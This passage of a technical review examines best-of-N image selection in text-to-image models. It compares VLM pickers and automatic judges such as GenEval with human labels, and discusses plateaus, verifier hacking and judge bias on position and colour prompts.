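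The 398 test prompts follow GenEval's templates. Of these, 79 specify a position, as in "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza". The other 319 specify one or more objects, exact counts or colours, with up to three colour bindings per prompt. The picker is InternVL3.5-8B, an open VLM with 8 billion parameters. It scores each image by VQAScore's method, using a single yes-or-no question about the whole prompt.

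Two automatic judges then check the chosen image. One is another VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers separate questions about each object, count, colour and position. The other finds the objects with the OWLv2 detector, applies GenEval's rules to them and uses a CLIP model to name their colours. In a time-stamped plan written before generating any test image, Bhatnagar fixed the picker, the number of candidates and the rule that both judges must pass an image.

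The human checks came after the main result. Three people who had no part in designing the study marked each statement in the prompt as true or false, without knowing which model had made the image. An image counted as correct only if every statement was true. Most images have a single label, but the labels look reliable because the two main labellers agreed on 98 of 100 images from the first check.

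### The plateau under the automatic judges

The table gives the match rate for images chosen from sixteen candidates, counting an image as a match only if both judges pass it. The last column gives the share of the possible improvement, from choosing at random to choosing perfectly, that the picker achieved.

| Picker | Match rate, N = 16 | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 41.2% | 0% |
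| PickScore | 46.5% | 15% |
| CLIPScore | 47.2% | 17% |
| VQAScore, with CLIP-FlanT5 | 54.1% | 38% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56.6% | 45% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.8% | 51% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 59.6% | 53% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 61.8% | 60% |
| Perfect picker | 75.6% | 100% |

The original VQAScore model captured 38% of the possible improvement, close to its 40% on the human-rated images of GenAI-Rank. The newer VLMs do better, though model size makes little difference within the InternVL family. On average, the 38B model ranks a prompt's images slightly more accurately than the 14B model (AUROC 0.833 against 0.828), but its top choices are correct slightly less often, and both differences are small enough to be noise.

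Bhatnagar's breakdown by prompt type puts the perfect picker at 80.6% for N = 32, so the results of InternVL3.5-8B divide as follows.

| Outcome for a prompt | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| The picker chooses a correct image | 58.8% | 60.3% |
| The candidates include a correct image, but the picker passes it over | 16.8% | 20.3% |
| The candidates include no correct image | 24.4% | 19.4% |

With 16 candidates, more prompts fail because no image is correct than because the VLM picks a wrong image when a correct one is available, but with 32 the reverse is true. Going from 16 to 32 gives another 5% of prompts at least one correct candidate, but the match rate rises by less than a third of that. FLUX.1-dev, a second generator tested on the same prompts, also levels off, with a match rate of 46.0% for one image, 62.1% for 16 and 63.9% for 32.

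The VLM picker's match rate shows little sign of falling as the number of candidates grows. Bhatnagar drew 128 candidates for each of the 156 hardest prompts, those on which the base or RL model passed the judges at most four times in 32. On these prompts the picker's match rate rises from 5.4% with a single image to 30.9% with 128, and is flat from about 120 onward, while a perfect picker reaches 76.9%. On the 140 prompts about objects that GenEval's detector doesn't know, the rate peaks at N = 20 and is 0.6 points lower at N = 32. That drop amounts to less than one prompt and comes at the right-hand end of the curve, the least reliable part. These curves can't rule out a fall at larger N.

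### Match rates according to people

People accept many images that the two judges reject. The next table shows the human verdicts from all three checks. The pickers' figures for each prompt group are calculated from Bhatnagar's counts for each prompt type.

| What people judged | All 398 prompts | 319 without a position | 79 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random base image | 58.0% | 65.8% | 26.6% |
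| 8B picker's choice from 16, first check | 70.4% | 75.5% | 49.4% |
| 8B picker's choice from 16, second check | 71.1% | 76.2% | 50.6% |
| 38B picker's choice from 16 | 75.4% | 80.3% | 55.7% |
| Any correct image among the first 8 | 79.1% | 85.9% | 51.9% |
| One RL image, range over the three checks | 76–79% | 73–76% | 86–92% |

By these figures, choosing from sixteen candidates adds 12 or 13 points to the match rate, compared with 17.6 under the automatic judges. The 12-to-13-point estimate is rough because people judged the random images and the picked images in separate checks. In an earlier set of 80 prompts, one labeller found a gain of 17.5 points, from 57.5% to 75.0%. The gain is clearly real, but its size is uncertain by several points.

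For the fifth row, labellers saw the base images for each prompt one at a time, up to eight, until they accepted one. This gives a human version of pass@8. The result implies that the 8B picker, with sixteen candidates, chose a wrong image when a correct one was available on at least 8% of prompts, and that the generator produced no correct image on at most 21%. On prompts without a position, a person needed only three images to do as well as the picker did with sixteen. The method somewhat overstates the base model's score, since labellers have up to eight chances per prompt to accept a wrong image by mistake.

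In the second check, the 38B version of InternVL3.5 chose from the same sixteen images as the 8B version. People accepted its choices 4.3 percentage points more often (95% interval 1.0 to 7.5). More than half of the net gain came from prompts that ask for two counts, such as three books and four bottles. Part of the gain may be luck, because the larger picker led by only 0.8 points on the automatic judges' scores when averaged over all possible sets of sixteen from the stored images. The larger picker adds only about 8% to the total time, since most of that time goes to generating the images.

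People also checked a curve that runs to 32 candidates, but there the two automatic judges picked the images instead of a VLM picker. They chose the first image that both passed, or the first candidate if no image passed both.

| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct according to people | 58.0% | 61.1% | 65.8% | 69.8% | 72.9% | 74.4% |

By the judges' verdicts, the success rate of the same procedure rises from about 41% to 81%. The true gain from 32 candidates is 16 points, compared with 39 when measured by the judges. The judges reject many correct images at N = 1, which makes the starting rate too low, and they wrongly pass more images at larger N. People rejected 8.4% of the images that were chosen from eight candidates and passed by both judges. On position prompts, about one in five of the base images that the judges passed was wrong.

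This changes how to interpret the "perfect picker" in the automatic results. At N = 16, it leads the 8B VLM picker by 17 points when the judges grade, but by only about two when people do. A picker that agreed fully with people would do better than both, since a person finds a correct image among eight for 79.1% of prompts. The same caution applies to *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, which reports that the base model can overtake its RL version when both generate many candidates. According to Bhatnagar, the picker in those experiments is the evaluation metric itself.

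### Why positions are different

On position prompts, the base model often produces no correct image for the picker to choose. People found a correct image among eight candidates for only 52% of these prompts, while a single image from the RL model was correct for 92% in the same check.

The success rate for position prompts averages 26.6% per image, but it varies enormously between prompts. Some arrangements come out right often and others almost never. If every position prompt had the average rate, eight images would include a correct one 92% of the time, but the observed figure is 52%. Of the 20 prompts that only the RL model solved within 128 tries, 13 ask for a position. Of the ten that the base model still failed after 1,024 tries, eight ask for both a position and unusual colours, like the green laptop and pink pizza.

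A further experiment suggests that the weakness lies in arranging the objects. On 33 prompts where RL helped a lot, Bhatnagar had one model start the image and the other finish it. When the RL model handled only the first 8 of 40 steps, which set the coarse structure of the picture, 89% of its advantage remained.

On the other 319 prompts, best-of-16 does slightly better than a single RL image in both human checks, by 2.2 and 1.6 points, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. A better picker would help here, since people find a correct image among eight candidates for 86% of the prompts, while the 8B picker chooses a correct image from sixteen for about 76%.

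In the first check, people rejected 118 of the picker's 398 choices. Counting prompts produced 50 of these errors, position prompts 40, colour prompts 19 and prompts for three objects 9, so swapped colours are not the main weakness of best-of-16 on these prompts. On prompts with three colour bindings, such as a red microwave, a brown broccoli and an orange tennis racket, people accepted 72% of the picks. An error on a position prompt can be a missing object rather than a misbinding. The labellers' marks for individual statements would show which it was, but Bhatnagar reports only the verdict on the whole image.

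Position is still difficult with a different generator and picker. Yin and colleagues chose the best of eight images from FLUX.1-dev and discarded those with poor scores. In the remaining images, a second VLM marked 47.6% of the requested positions as wrong, compared with 29.6% of the counts and 4.3% of the objects.

### True matches per error among approved picks

If a system used the VLM picker and released only the choices that the VLM judge approved, its users would receive some wrong images along with the true matches. The human labels show how many true matches they would receive for each wrong image.

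In the first check, people called 280 picks correct and 118 wrong. The VLM judge passed 266 of the correct picks (95.0%) and 41 of the wrong ones (34.7%), so the approved picks contain about 6.5 true matches per error. The table shows the same calculation for the RL images and for the second check, which used a new random draw.

| | Picks, first check | RL images, first check | Picks, second check | RL images, second check |
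|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, according to people | 280 | 302 | 283 | 309 |
| Wrong, according to people | 118 | 96 | 115 | 89 |
| Correct images that the VLM judge passes | 95.0% | 95.0% | 93.3% | 94.2% |
| Wrong images that the VLM judge passes | 34.7% | 18.8% | 40.9% | 6.7% |
| True matches per error among approved images | 6.5 | 16 | 5.6 | 49 |

The value of 49 is based on only six wrong images, so it is imprecise. In the first check, the ratio for the RL images is about 2.5 times the ratio for the picks. The RL model was right more often to begin with, which accounts for a factor of only 1.3. The rest comes from the judge approving a smaller share of the RL model's mistakes.

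About 13% of the picks the judge approved in the first check are wrong, and this can't be seen from the judge's own results. A stricter threshold barely helps. When Bhatnagar raised the required probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.82, the judge still passed 40.0% of the wrong picks in the second check. Requiring the detector's approval as well works better. In the first check, it raises the ratio among approved picks to about 17 correct for each wrong one, but the two judges together reject 62 of the 280 correct picks.

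### Do the picks collect errors that VLMs overlook?

Bhatnagar attributes the high false-pass rate to the VLM picker, which leaves mistakes that other VLMs also miss. Two further VLM judges each passed about a third of the wrong picks in the two checks (32.2% and 35.7% for Idefics3-8B, 33.1% and 35.7% for Qwen3-VL-32B), compared with 7.9% to 17.7% of the wrong RL images.

Studies of shared errors make this plausible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models share more mistakes when they are accurate or have the same developer or architecture, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models grow more capable. In image captioning, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that VLM judges tend to favour their own captions, and that models within some families seem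 to favour each other's. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL both contain a Qwen3 language model, which might lead them to make the same mistakes. But Idefics3 uses a Llama language model and passes almost as many of the wrong picks, so a shared language model can't be the whole cause.

Bhatnagar also notes that the VLM judge rates the choices of Gemma-3 and the original VQAScore model lower than those of InternVL3.5-8B, and takes this as a sign that the judge misses the mistakes of pickers similar to itself. The evidence for this is thin, because the two models may simply be weaker pickers. Their match rates are 3.2 and 4.5 points lower under the VLM judge, and still 2.1 and 4.6 points lower when the detector must also agree.

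A harder problem for the explanation is that the wrong picks and the wrong RL images come from different prompts. In the first check, 40 of the 118 wrong picks were for position prompts, but only 11 of the 96 wrong RL images were. If the judge passed 82% of wrong images for position prompts and 11% of other wrong images, whichever model had made them, it would pass almost exactly the observed 34.7% of wrong picks and 18.8% of wrong RL images, without any effect from selection. The results on the other 319 prompts fit this account. The judge and people both put best-of-16 ahead of RL by seven prompts there, so all of the judge's error in comparing the two came from position prompts.

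VLMs seem to be lenient about positions. In *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, generative VLMs accepted about 75% to 80% of absurd statements and were weakest on spatial relations. *KnowVis* (2026), which tests whether generated images reflect world knowledge, found a milder problem. Its VLM judge agreed with people on 89% of 774 questions about relations between things, but was sometimes too generous.

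However, the mix of prompts can't explain the second check, where the judge passed 47 wrong picks and only 6 wrong RL images. Even if those 47 included all 39 wrong picks for position prompts, the judge would still have passed 8 of the other 76 wrong picks. At those rates, it should have passed about 16 wrong RL images. The two groups must therefore differ in something besides the share of position prompts. The difference could come from selection, or the RL model could make mistakes that are easier to see.

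A comparison with wrong base images that no picker selected would settle this, because they come from the same generator as the picks. The published figures for such images cover only the rule that both judges must pass an image. On the 80 prompts mentioned above, Bhatnagar's reported precision and recall imply that this rule passed one of 34 wrong random base images, one of 20 wrong picks and none of 19 wrong RL images. These are too few false passes to compare the groups. In the third check, people rejected 167 randomly drawn base images, so a proper test would only require looking up whether the VLM judge passed them.

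For now, unselected images from another study, which used a different generator and different prompts, give a very loose comparison. The VLM filter in *VisionFoundry* (2026), a method that generates training images for VLMs, passed one of the 31 wrong images (3.2%) in an audited run of 140 generations.

Bhatnagar cites Yin and colleagues for the broader point that a judge that is accurate on random images may not be accurate on selected ones, but their figures only partly support this. At one fixed threshold, single images that passed had an average loss of 0.211, and the best of sixteen had 0.225. The shift towards harder prompts described earlier adds 0.108 to the average loss, while taking the highest-scoring image instead of an average passing one removes 0.094. In the search that stops at the first image to pass, the loss rises to 0.310, almost entirely because of the same shift.

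So within a prompt, stronger selection gave images that the second VLM rated higher. This doesn't refute Bhatnagar, because the picker in that experiment (Qwen2.5-VL) and the judge (Qwen3-VL) are two generations of one family. If they make the same mistakes in judging images, the errors in question would look like improvements.

VLM judges can also obscure differences between generators on unselected images. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several VLM judges with people on 2,280 unselected images from two newer generators. The task was to count objects, or parts of objects such as the drawers of a dresser. Every combination of judge and instructions found a smaller difference between the generators than people did, by 7.5 to 25.0 points. When Li and colleagues added a third generator, all four set-ups they tested ranked it incorrectly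 against one of the other two. The VLM judge's failure to detect RL's lead over best-of-16 is therefore weak evidence about selection.

Selection probably raises the false-pass rate, since the result of the second check is hard to explain by positions alone. It is unknown how much of the difference between 34.7% and 18.8% is due to selection. There is much stronger evidence that VLM judges approve about a third or more of this picker's mistakes, as three judges did so in both checks.

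### The detector judge errs the other way

An alternative judge based on object detection works on a different principle from the picker and makes fewer false passes, accepting 13.6% of the wrong picks in the first check. But it also rejects many correct images, and a larger share of the picker's than of the RL model's. It passed 78.9% of the correct picks and 89.7% of the correct RL images.

| Judge, first check | Best-of-16 | One RL image | Difference |
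|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 points |
| Detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 points |
| VLM judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 points |
| Both judges must pass | 58.0% | 68.1% | −10.1 points |

The detector judge roughly doubles the RL model's lead, and the VLM judge removes it. The second check gave similar results. RL was 6.5 points ahead when judged by people and 10.3 points ahead under the detector judge, but 3.5 points behind under the VLM judge.

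The detector judge passes correct RL images more often than correct picks, mostly because of colours. On prompts that mention a colour, it passed 60.7% of the correct picks and 81.8% of the correct RL images. On the rest, the two rates differed by about five points. The judge identifies colours with the same CLIP classifier as the GenEval reward, so the RL model had been trained against part of the judge. After Bhatnagar replaced that classifier with SigLIP, which was not used in training, the gap on colour prompts fell from 22.8 to 20.6 points in the first check and from 23.1 to 12.6 in the second. RL may have taught the model to paint colours that are easy for any check of this kind to identify, but Bhatnagar did not test this.

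This error matters for colour binding even where no RL model is involved. On prompts with three coloured objects, people accepted 72% of the best-of-16 picks, while the two-judge rule accepted only 24.7%. A perfect picker would score 66.1% under that rule, so the picker seems to miss most of the correct bindings, but much of that apparent failure comes from the judges. Their errors may also partly explain the InternVL pickers' low AUROC on colour bindings, which is 0.66 to 0.69 by the same rule.

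## Searches over dozens to thousands of candidates

People have judged whether the chosen image matches its prompt only in searches of up to 32 candidates. Larger searches have used up to 2,048 images per prompt, but in nearly all of them another model graded the results. When scores in these studies rise, level off or fall as candidates are added, the cause may be the images, the grading model, or a similarity between the grading model and the model that chose the image.

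### The best score rises with the logarithm of N

Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, generated 500 images for each of the 200 DrawBench prompts. Their generator, Infinity-2B, builds an image in 13 steps from coarse to fine. They scored every image with CLIPScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic score, which rates visual appeal and ignores the prompt. For each N up to 500, they drew N of a prompt's images at random, noted the best score, and averaged over ten such draws. All three scores roughly followed

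expected best score ≈ α log N + β,

where the constants α and β depend on the score.

Any score whose high values become rarer at a steady rate gives a curve like this. If images become ten times rarer with each 0.1-point increase in score, ten times as many candidates will raise the best score by about 0.1, whether or not the score is related to the prompt.

Over the full range, growth may be slower than logarithmic. Selecting the image with the highest ImageReward score raised the average score of the selected images from 0.94 with one candidate to 1.41 with 54, 1.48 with 195 and 1.52 with 390. A logarithmic curve through the first two values would reach 1.56 at 195 candidates and 1.64 at 390. Assuming instead that each prompt's scores are normally distributed gives 1.50 and 1.55, which are closer to the measured averages.

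In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) gave each search up to 300 seconds per prompt. When ImageReward was used both to pick images and to score them, the score jumped once there was a small pool of candidates and then stayed flat. They suspect overoptimization, in which ImageReward's scores favor a narrow kind of image and no longer distinguish between candidates. The flat stretch could also be slow growth, since the best score in a pool normally rises more slowly as candidates are added. The jump was 270%, but that figure means little because ImageReward has no natural zero, and a starting average near zero inflates any percentage gain. The same comparison gave a 26% gain for VQAScore.

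### What the other scores did

Riise and colleagues also measured each picker's choices with the two scores that had not done the picking.

| Picker | Candidates | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 6.06 |
| CLIPScore | 54 | 0.78 | 1.08 | 5.91 |
| CLIPScore | 195 | 0.79 | 1.13 | 5.88 |
| CLIPScore | 390 | 0.80 | 1.09 | 5.83 |
| ImageReward | 54 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 6.06 |
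| ImageReward | 195 | 0.73 | 1.48 | 6.05 |
| ImageReward | 390 | 0.72 | 1.52 | 6.11 |
| Aesthetic | 54 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 6.92 |
| Aesthetic | 195 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 7.08 |
| Aesthetic | 390 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 7.19 |

When images are selected by CLIPScore, ImageReward rises to 1.13 and then falls to 1.09, a drop that is probably noise. A fourth selection method, which averaged the rankings from all three scores, produced a larger fluctuation in ImageReward, from 1.21 to 1.16 to 1.28, even though ImageReward made up a third of that average. It is more likely that selecting by CLIPScore had produced nearly all of its gain in ImageReward by 54 candidates.

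The aesthetic score falls more steadily under CLIPScore, and a second study, described below, found the same fall with another generator. But a plainer image can still have its colours on the right objects, so a lower aesthetic score does not necessarily mean a lower match rate. Conversely, the aesthetic picker chose an attractive image with no ring from 390 candidates for "a metallic ring and a fluffy hat".

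Each of the three pickers in the table does best on its own score. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) reports the same for eight pickers used with beam search, which drops weak images before they are finished.

### Verifier hacking

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, coined the term "verifier hacking" for a search that converges on its picker's biases. They first saw it when an image classifier picked candidates from a generator that receives a category, such as a kind of animal, instead of a prompt. As the search grew, the Inception Score kept improving, but the Fréchet Inception Distance suddenly began to worsen. Separate measures of realism and variety showed that this happened because the chosen images became more alike, though they stayed realistic.

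The reversal is real, but it occurs in a measure that describes a whole collection of images. Someone who asks for one picture of a red cube and a blue sphere would not notice it, and the match rate could be rising at the same time.

When Ma and colleagues chose among 96 FLUX.1-dev images per DrawBench prompt, selecting for one quality score lowered another. Selection by the aesthetic score raised that score from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.69. Selection by CLIPScore raised CLIPScore to 0.82 but lowered the aesthetic score to 5.68. They also used a Gemini 1.5 model to grade the images on five qualities, from 0 to 100. The average grade was 84.3 for unselected images, 86.0 for those selected by aesthetic score, 86.2 by CLIPScore and 87.1 by ImageReward, so by this measure none of the three methods lowered overall quality.

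Ma and colleagues argue that search can do only limited damage because it returns images the generator would have produced anyway. Fine-tuning on a score, by contrast, can make the generator collapse onto a single high-scoring style. The argument supports expecting realistic images from search, but it gives much less reason to expect correct binding, since the generator also produces realistic images with swapped attributes, such as a blue cube beside a red sphere when the prompt asked for a red cube beside a blue sphere.

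They blame part of the hacking on best-of-N itself, which draws from the whole space of starting noise and so soon finds the rare images that a picker overrates. One of their alternatives, zero-order search, stays near a starting point:

1. It draws one random noise pattern.
2. It makes several variations at a fixed small distance from that pattern.
3. It generates an image from each variation and scores it.
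4. It moves to the best variation and repeats from step 2.

Local search is slow to reach extreme scores, good or bad. With ImageReward as picker and the same budget, zero-order search reached an ImageReward of 1.50 and best-of-N reached 1.58. The Gemini judge also scored best-of-N higher, at 87.1 to 86.2, and did so with every other picker tested. So at around 96 candidates, local search avoided some hacking mostly by selecting less strongly, which also gave up some real improvement. In the category experiments, local search with larger steps showed the same loss of variety.

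The Gemini grades also provide one of the few curves from a judge unrelated to the picker, which used the average ranking of CLIPScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score. The table shows Gemini's grade for accuracy to the prompt.

| Generator | 1 image | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 89.4 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 93.8 |
| PixArt-Σ | 84.6 | 87.9 | 88.2 | 89.3 |

Accuracy was still rising at 64 candidates for both generators, but it is an average grade that includes partial credit. Accuracy accounts for only about a quarter of the rise in FLUX's overall grade, and most of the rest came from originality and emotional resonance.

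### Colour, position and a judge related to the picker

Both studies also used versions of T2I-CompBench, a benchmark for compositional prompts. BLIP-VQA, a question-answering model, scores colours, shapes and textures, and UniDet, a detector, scores positions and counts. The values are average scores from 0 to 1.

| Study | Picker | Colour | Shape | Texture | Position | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
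| Ma and colleagues, N = 64 | None | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| | Aesthetic | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| | CLIPScore | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| | ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Riise and colleagues, N = 195 | None | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| | Aesthetic | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| | CLIPScore | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
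| | ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| | LLaVA-OneVision | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

With 195 candidates from Infinity-2B, selecting by CLIPScore does not improve the position score, while selecting with LLaVA-OneVision, a VLM fine-tuned to check images against prompts, raises it by 0.10. This is consistent with the earlier sections' findings on single-vector scores. But with 64 candidates from FLUX, CLIPScore raised the position score from 0.24 to 0.30. Because the two results differ in generator as well as N, they don't show that CLIPScore's gain on position disappears somewhere between 64 and 195 candidates.

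ImageReward's lead on colour, shape and texture may be inflated, because ImageReward and the judge for those three columns are both built on BLIP and may make the same scoring errors. ImageReward has no lead over LLaVA-OneVision in the columns that UniDet judges. A shared bias would explain this difference, but so would LLaVA-OneVision being better at assessing positions. Some of the lead is probably real, because ImageReward also agreed best with people on shape and texture in the comparison by Kasaei and colleagues.

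Ties also explain part of the difference. LLaVA-OneVision gives a yes-or-no verdict, so many of the 195 candidates may tie. When Riise and colleagues broke ties with ImageReward, the colour score rose from 0.82 to 0.84 and the texture score from 0.72 to 0.75, while the position score stayed about the same at 0.35. LLaVA-OneVision also takes 0.5 seconds per image, compared with 0.025 for ImageReward and 0.8 to generate the image.

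### Best-of-2048 under GenEval

In the largest search, Xie, Chen and colleagues (*SANA 1.5*, 2025) picked from 2,048 images per prompt and evaluated the results with GenEval. The table also shows the same method's results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older generator.

| GenEval category | SANA-1.5, one image | SANA-1.5, best of 2,048 | SD 1.5, one image | SD 1.5, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
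| One object | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| Count | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Colour of one object | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Position | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.87 |

Xie and colleagues report that accuracy improves consistently as N grows, with no plateau, and compare the pattern to the logarithmic gains of language models. Generating 2,048 images takes more than two hours at the generator's speed of 0.26 images per second on one A100 graphics card. Picking the best image adds about 18% to the computation.

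The picker is a 2-billion-parameter VLM that compares images two at a time. An image that gets a "yes" beats one that gets a "no", and the model's confidence breaks ties. Xie and colleagues first tried GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but both models gave different ratings on different runs and favoured whichever image came first. The team therefore trained its own picker on about two million images from another generator, with prompts in GenEval's style. The training set excluded GenEval's test prompts, but its "yes" and "no" labels came from GenEval's software.

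The picker has therefore learned to predict GenEval's judgments. This is desirable where GenEval is right, but the picker can also learn GenEval's mistakes, and a search over 2,048 images offers many chances to select an image that GenEval wrongly passes. If 1% of a generator's images are such false passes, 2,048 candidates contain about 20.

### How far GenEval has drifted from people

GenEval's checks, which cover 553 prompts, have known weak points. GenEval masks out the background before using CLIP to classify an object's colour, but the masks fail on objects with holes. It determines positions from the detector's bounding boxes, so a suitcase correctly drawn under a table can fail because the two boxes overlap too much. In 2023, GenEval's results matched human judgments on 83% of images, and on 91% of the images where all the human raters agreed.

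*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked it again with 23,226 human annotations of images from eight generators. Each row below covers one image per prompt, without best-of-N selection.

| Generator | GenEval | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | +2.4 points |
| SD-XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | −3.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | −10.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | −11.0 |
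| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | −17.7 |

GenEval has become too strict. At least 17.7% of Gemini's images are correct but rejected by GenEval, which is about one in five of its correct images. Kamath and colleagues attribute this to a change in what generators draw. A detector trained on ordinary photographs, where dining tables usually have chairs or people around them, may not recognise a newer model's picture of a table alone.

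The best-of-2048 GenEval score of 96% is well above the highest score that Kamath and colleagues found for any model, which was 87.2%, even though they had a language model expand the prompts first, which helps generators. People accepted about 95% of the images from each of the four newest models in that study. Selection must therefore have favoured images that GenEval scores correctly, as well as images that match the prompt.

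A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose people would accept 92% of a generator's single images, and GenEval passes 88% of those and none of the rest. The single-image score is then 81%. If the picker finds images that are both correct and easy for the detector to recognize, the score might rise 15 points to 96%, while the true match rate rises only five points to 97%.

Stable Diffusion 1.5's 45-point gain is harder to attribute to scoring errors. Its starting score of 0.42 is probably about right, because GenEval was close to human judgement for Stable Diffusion 2.1, a generator of about the same age. Strictness therefore can't account for much of the gain. Images that GenEval wrongly passed might account for some of it, especially on position, where the score rises from 0.04 to 0.75. Nobody has published human labels for these selected images.

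Optimizing against GenEval also distorts comparisons in other settings. In Bhatnagar's study, the RL model led best-of-16 by about six points in human evaluation, but by 15 points under the GenEval reward it had trained on.

### When the judge does the picking

Some studies select images with the benchmark's own scorer instead of a separate reranker. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) does this on GenEval and two other benchmarks, starting with one image and repeatedly doubling the number. This measures pass@N, the share of prompts for which at least one of N images passes the automatic check. That share can't fall as N grows, so it can't show whether adding candidates eventually reduces the share of true matches.

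Measured pass@N can also rise because the judge passes some wrong images. At large N, even a fairly accurate judge can make a prompt look solved when the generator never gets it right. If the judge passes 1% of the wrong images for such a prompt, measured pass@N is 47% with 64 candidates and 92% with 256.

Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, used a judge as picker on a smaller scale and more usefully, as an upper limit for real pickers. They drew images one at a time, up to four or five, and kept the first that a picker accepted, or the highest-scoring one if the picker accepted none. The arithmetic for pickers that accept or reject, extended to cover cases where no image is accepted, predicted measured accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points at every budget from one image to five. Most of the gain came within the first two or three images.

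One study compared two VLMs for picking images: a small one trained for GenEval-style prompts and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general one. Using GenEval's scoring as the reference, the trained picker accepted 81–93% of correct images and 5–15% of wrong ones, depending on the generator. The general picker accepted 93–98% of correct images and 40–70% of wrong ones. With up to five images from the generator Z-Image-Turbo, the trained picker raised the GenEval score from 74.6% to 82.7%, while the general one reached 80.3% even with a specially tuned threshold.

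The advantage disappeared on GenEval 2, whose prompts combine three to ten objects, attributes, counts and relations. Qwen3-VL-8B answers a question about each. The main score is a geometric mean, so one clear failure gives the whole image a low score.

| Picker, up to five images from Z-Image-Turbo | GenEval 2 score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.4 |
| VLM trained for GenEval-style prompts | 34.6 |
| Large general-purpose VLM, reported in another paper | 43.5 |
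| The benchmark's own judge | 48.7 |

The trained picker rarely accepted any image for these long prompts, so unfamiliar prompts explain part of its poor results. Its earlier lead may also have depended on having learned patterns specific to GenEval. Either way, a strong result on GenEval is poor evidence that the same picker will work elsewhere. The limit of 48.7 is also not a match rate. The same method gives 44.6 for single images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while people accept 31.0% of them.

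Colours remain a weak spot even on GenEval. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the trained picker fell furthest short of GenEval's own judge on prompts with two coloured objects. For FLUX.1-schnell, the picker's choices scored 0.69 on these prompts, and the judge's scored 0.86. The best-of-2048 results are also lowest in this category. The picker may be failing to recognise correct colour bindings, or GenEval's colour check may be too erratic to predict.

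### Which plateaus and reversals hold up

A strict judge can make scores plateau even when the chosen images are all correct. GenEval rejects about one in five of Gemini's correct images, so if a picker's choices were unrelated to whatever makes the detector fail, no number of candidates would lift the score much above 81%. A picker trained on the judge's labels can score higher, so the lack of a plateau in the best-of-2048 results is no firmer evidence about the images than a plateau would be. Li and colleagues show a single image that passes or fails depending on the automatic judge and how it is used, so the curve can change shape even if the images stay the same.

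The best-supported plateau is still the one between 16 and 32 candidates, which people checked. Coarse scores should cause other plateaus with any judge, because adding candidates that tie for the top score doesn't change the odds of selecting a true match. When Rawal and colleagues had a VLM rate images from 1 to 10, more than 80% of prompts had a tie for the top score, and about 30% had a tie among 20 or more candidates.

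There is good evidence that a large search makes a collection of images less varied, and that selecting by CLIPScore makes images less attractive according to an aesthetic model. Selecting by the aesthetic score seems to make images match the prompt somewhat less closely, which is unsurprising because that score doesn't take the prompt into account. For scores that do, theory predicts that the match rate falls at hundreds of candidates, but this has not yet been established.

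## Ways to get more true matches from the same candidates

Best-of-N fails on a prompt either because the picker selects a wrong image over a correct one or because the generator produces no correct image. Contrasting prompts and combined pickers address selection errors by changing the scores. Repairing images and rewriting the prompt address the lack of a correct image by changing some of the candidates, while keeping the total number of images the same. Another option is to keep the same scores and candidates but limit how strongly the picker favors high scores, in case the highest-scoring images are misbindings.

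### Scoring each image against contrasting prompts

Some images score high whatever the caption, which is one reason CLIP did so badly on Winoground. TextNorm, a method that Kim and colleagues published with their fifty-image dataset, corrects for this. It scores every candidate against the requested prompt x₀ and also against m similar prompts x₁, …, x_m that mean something else. With r(x, y) for the picker's score of image y under prompt x, the new score is

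exp(r(x₀, y)/τ) / [exp(r(x₀, y)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(r(xⱼ, y)/τ)],

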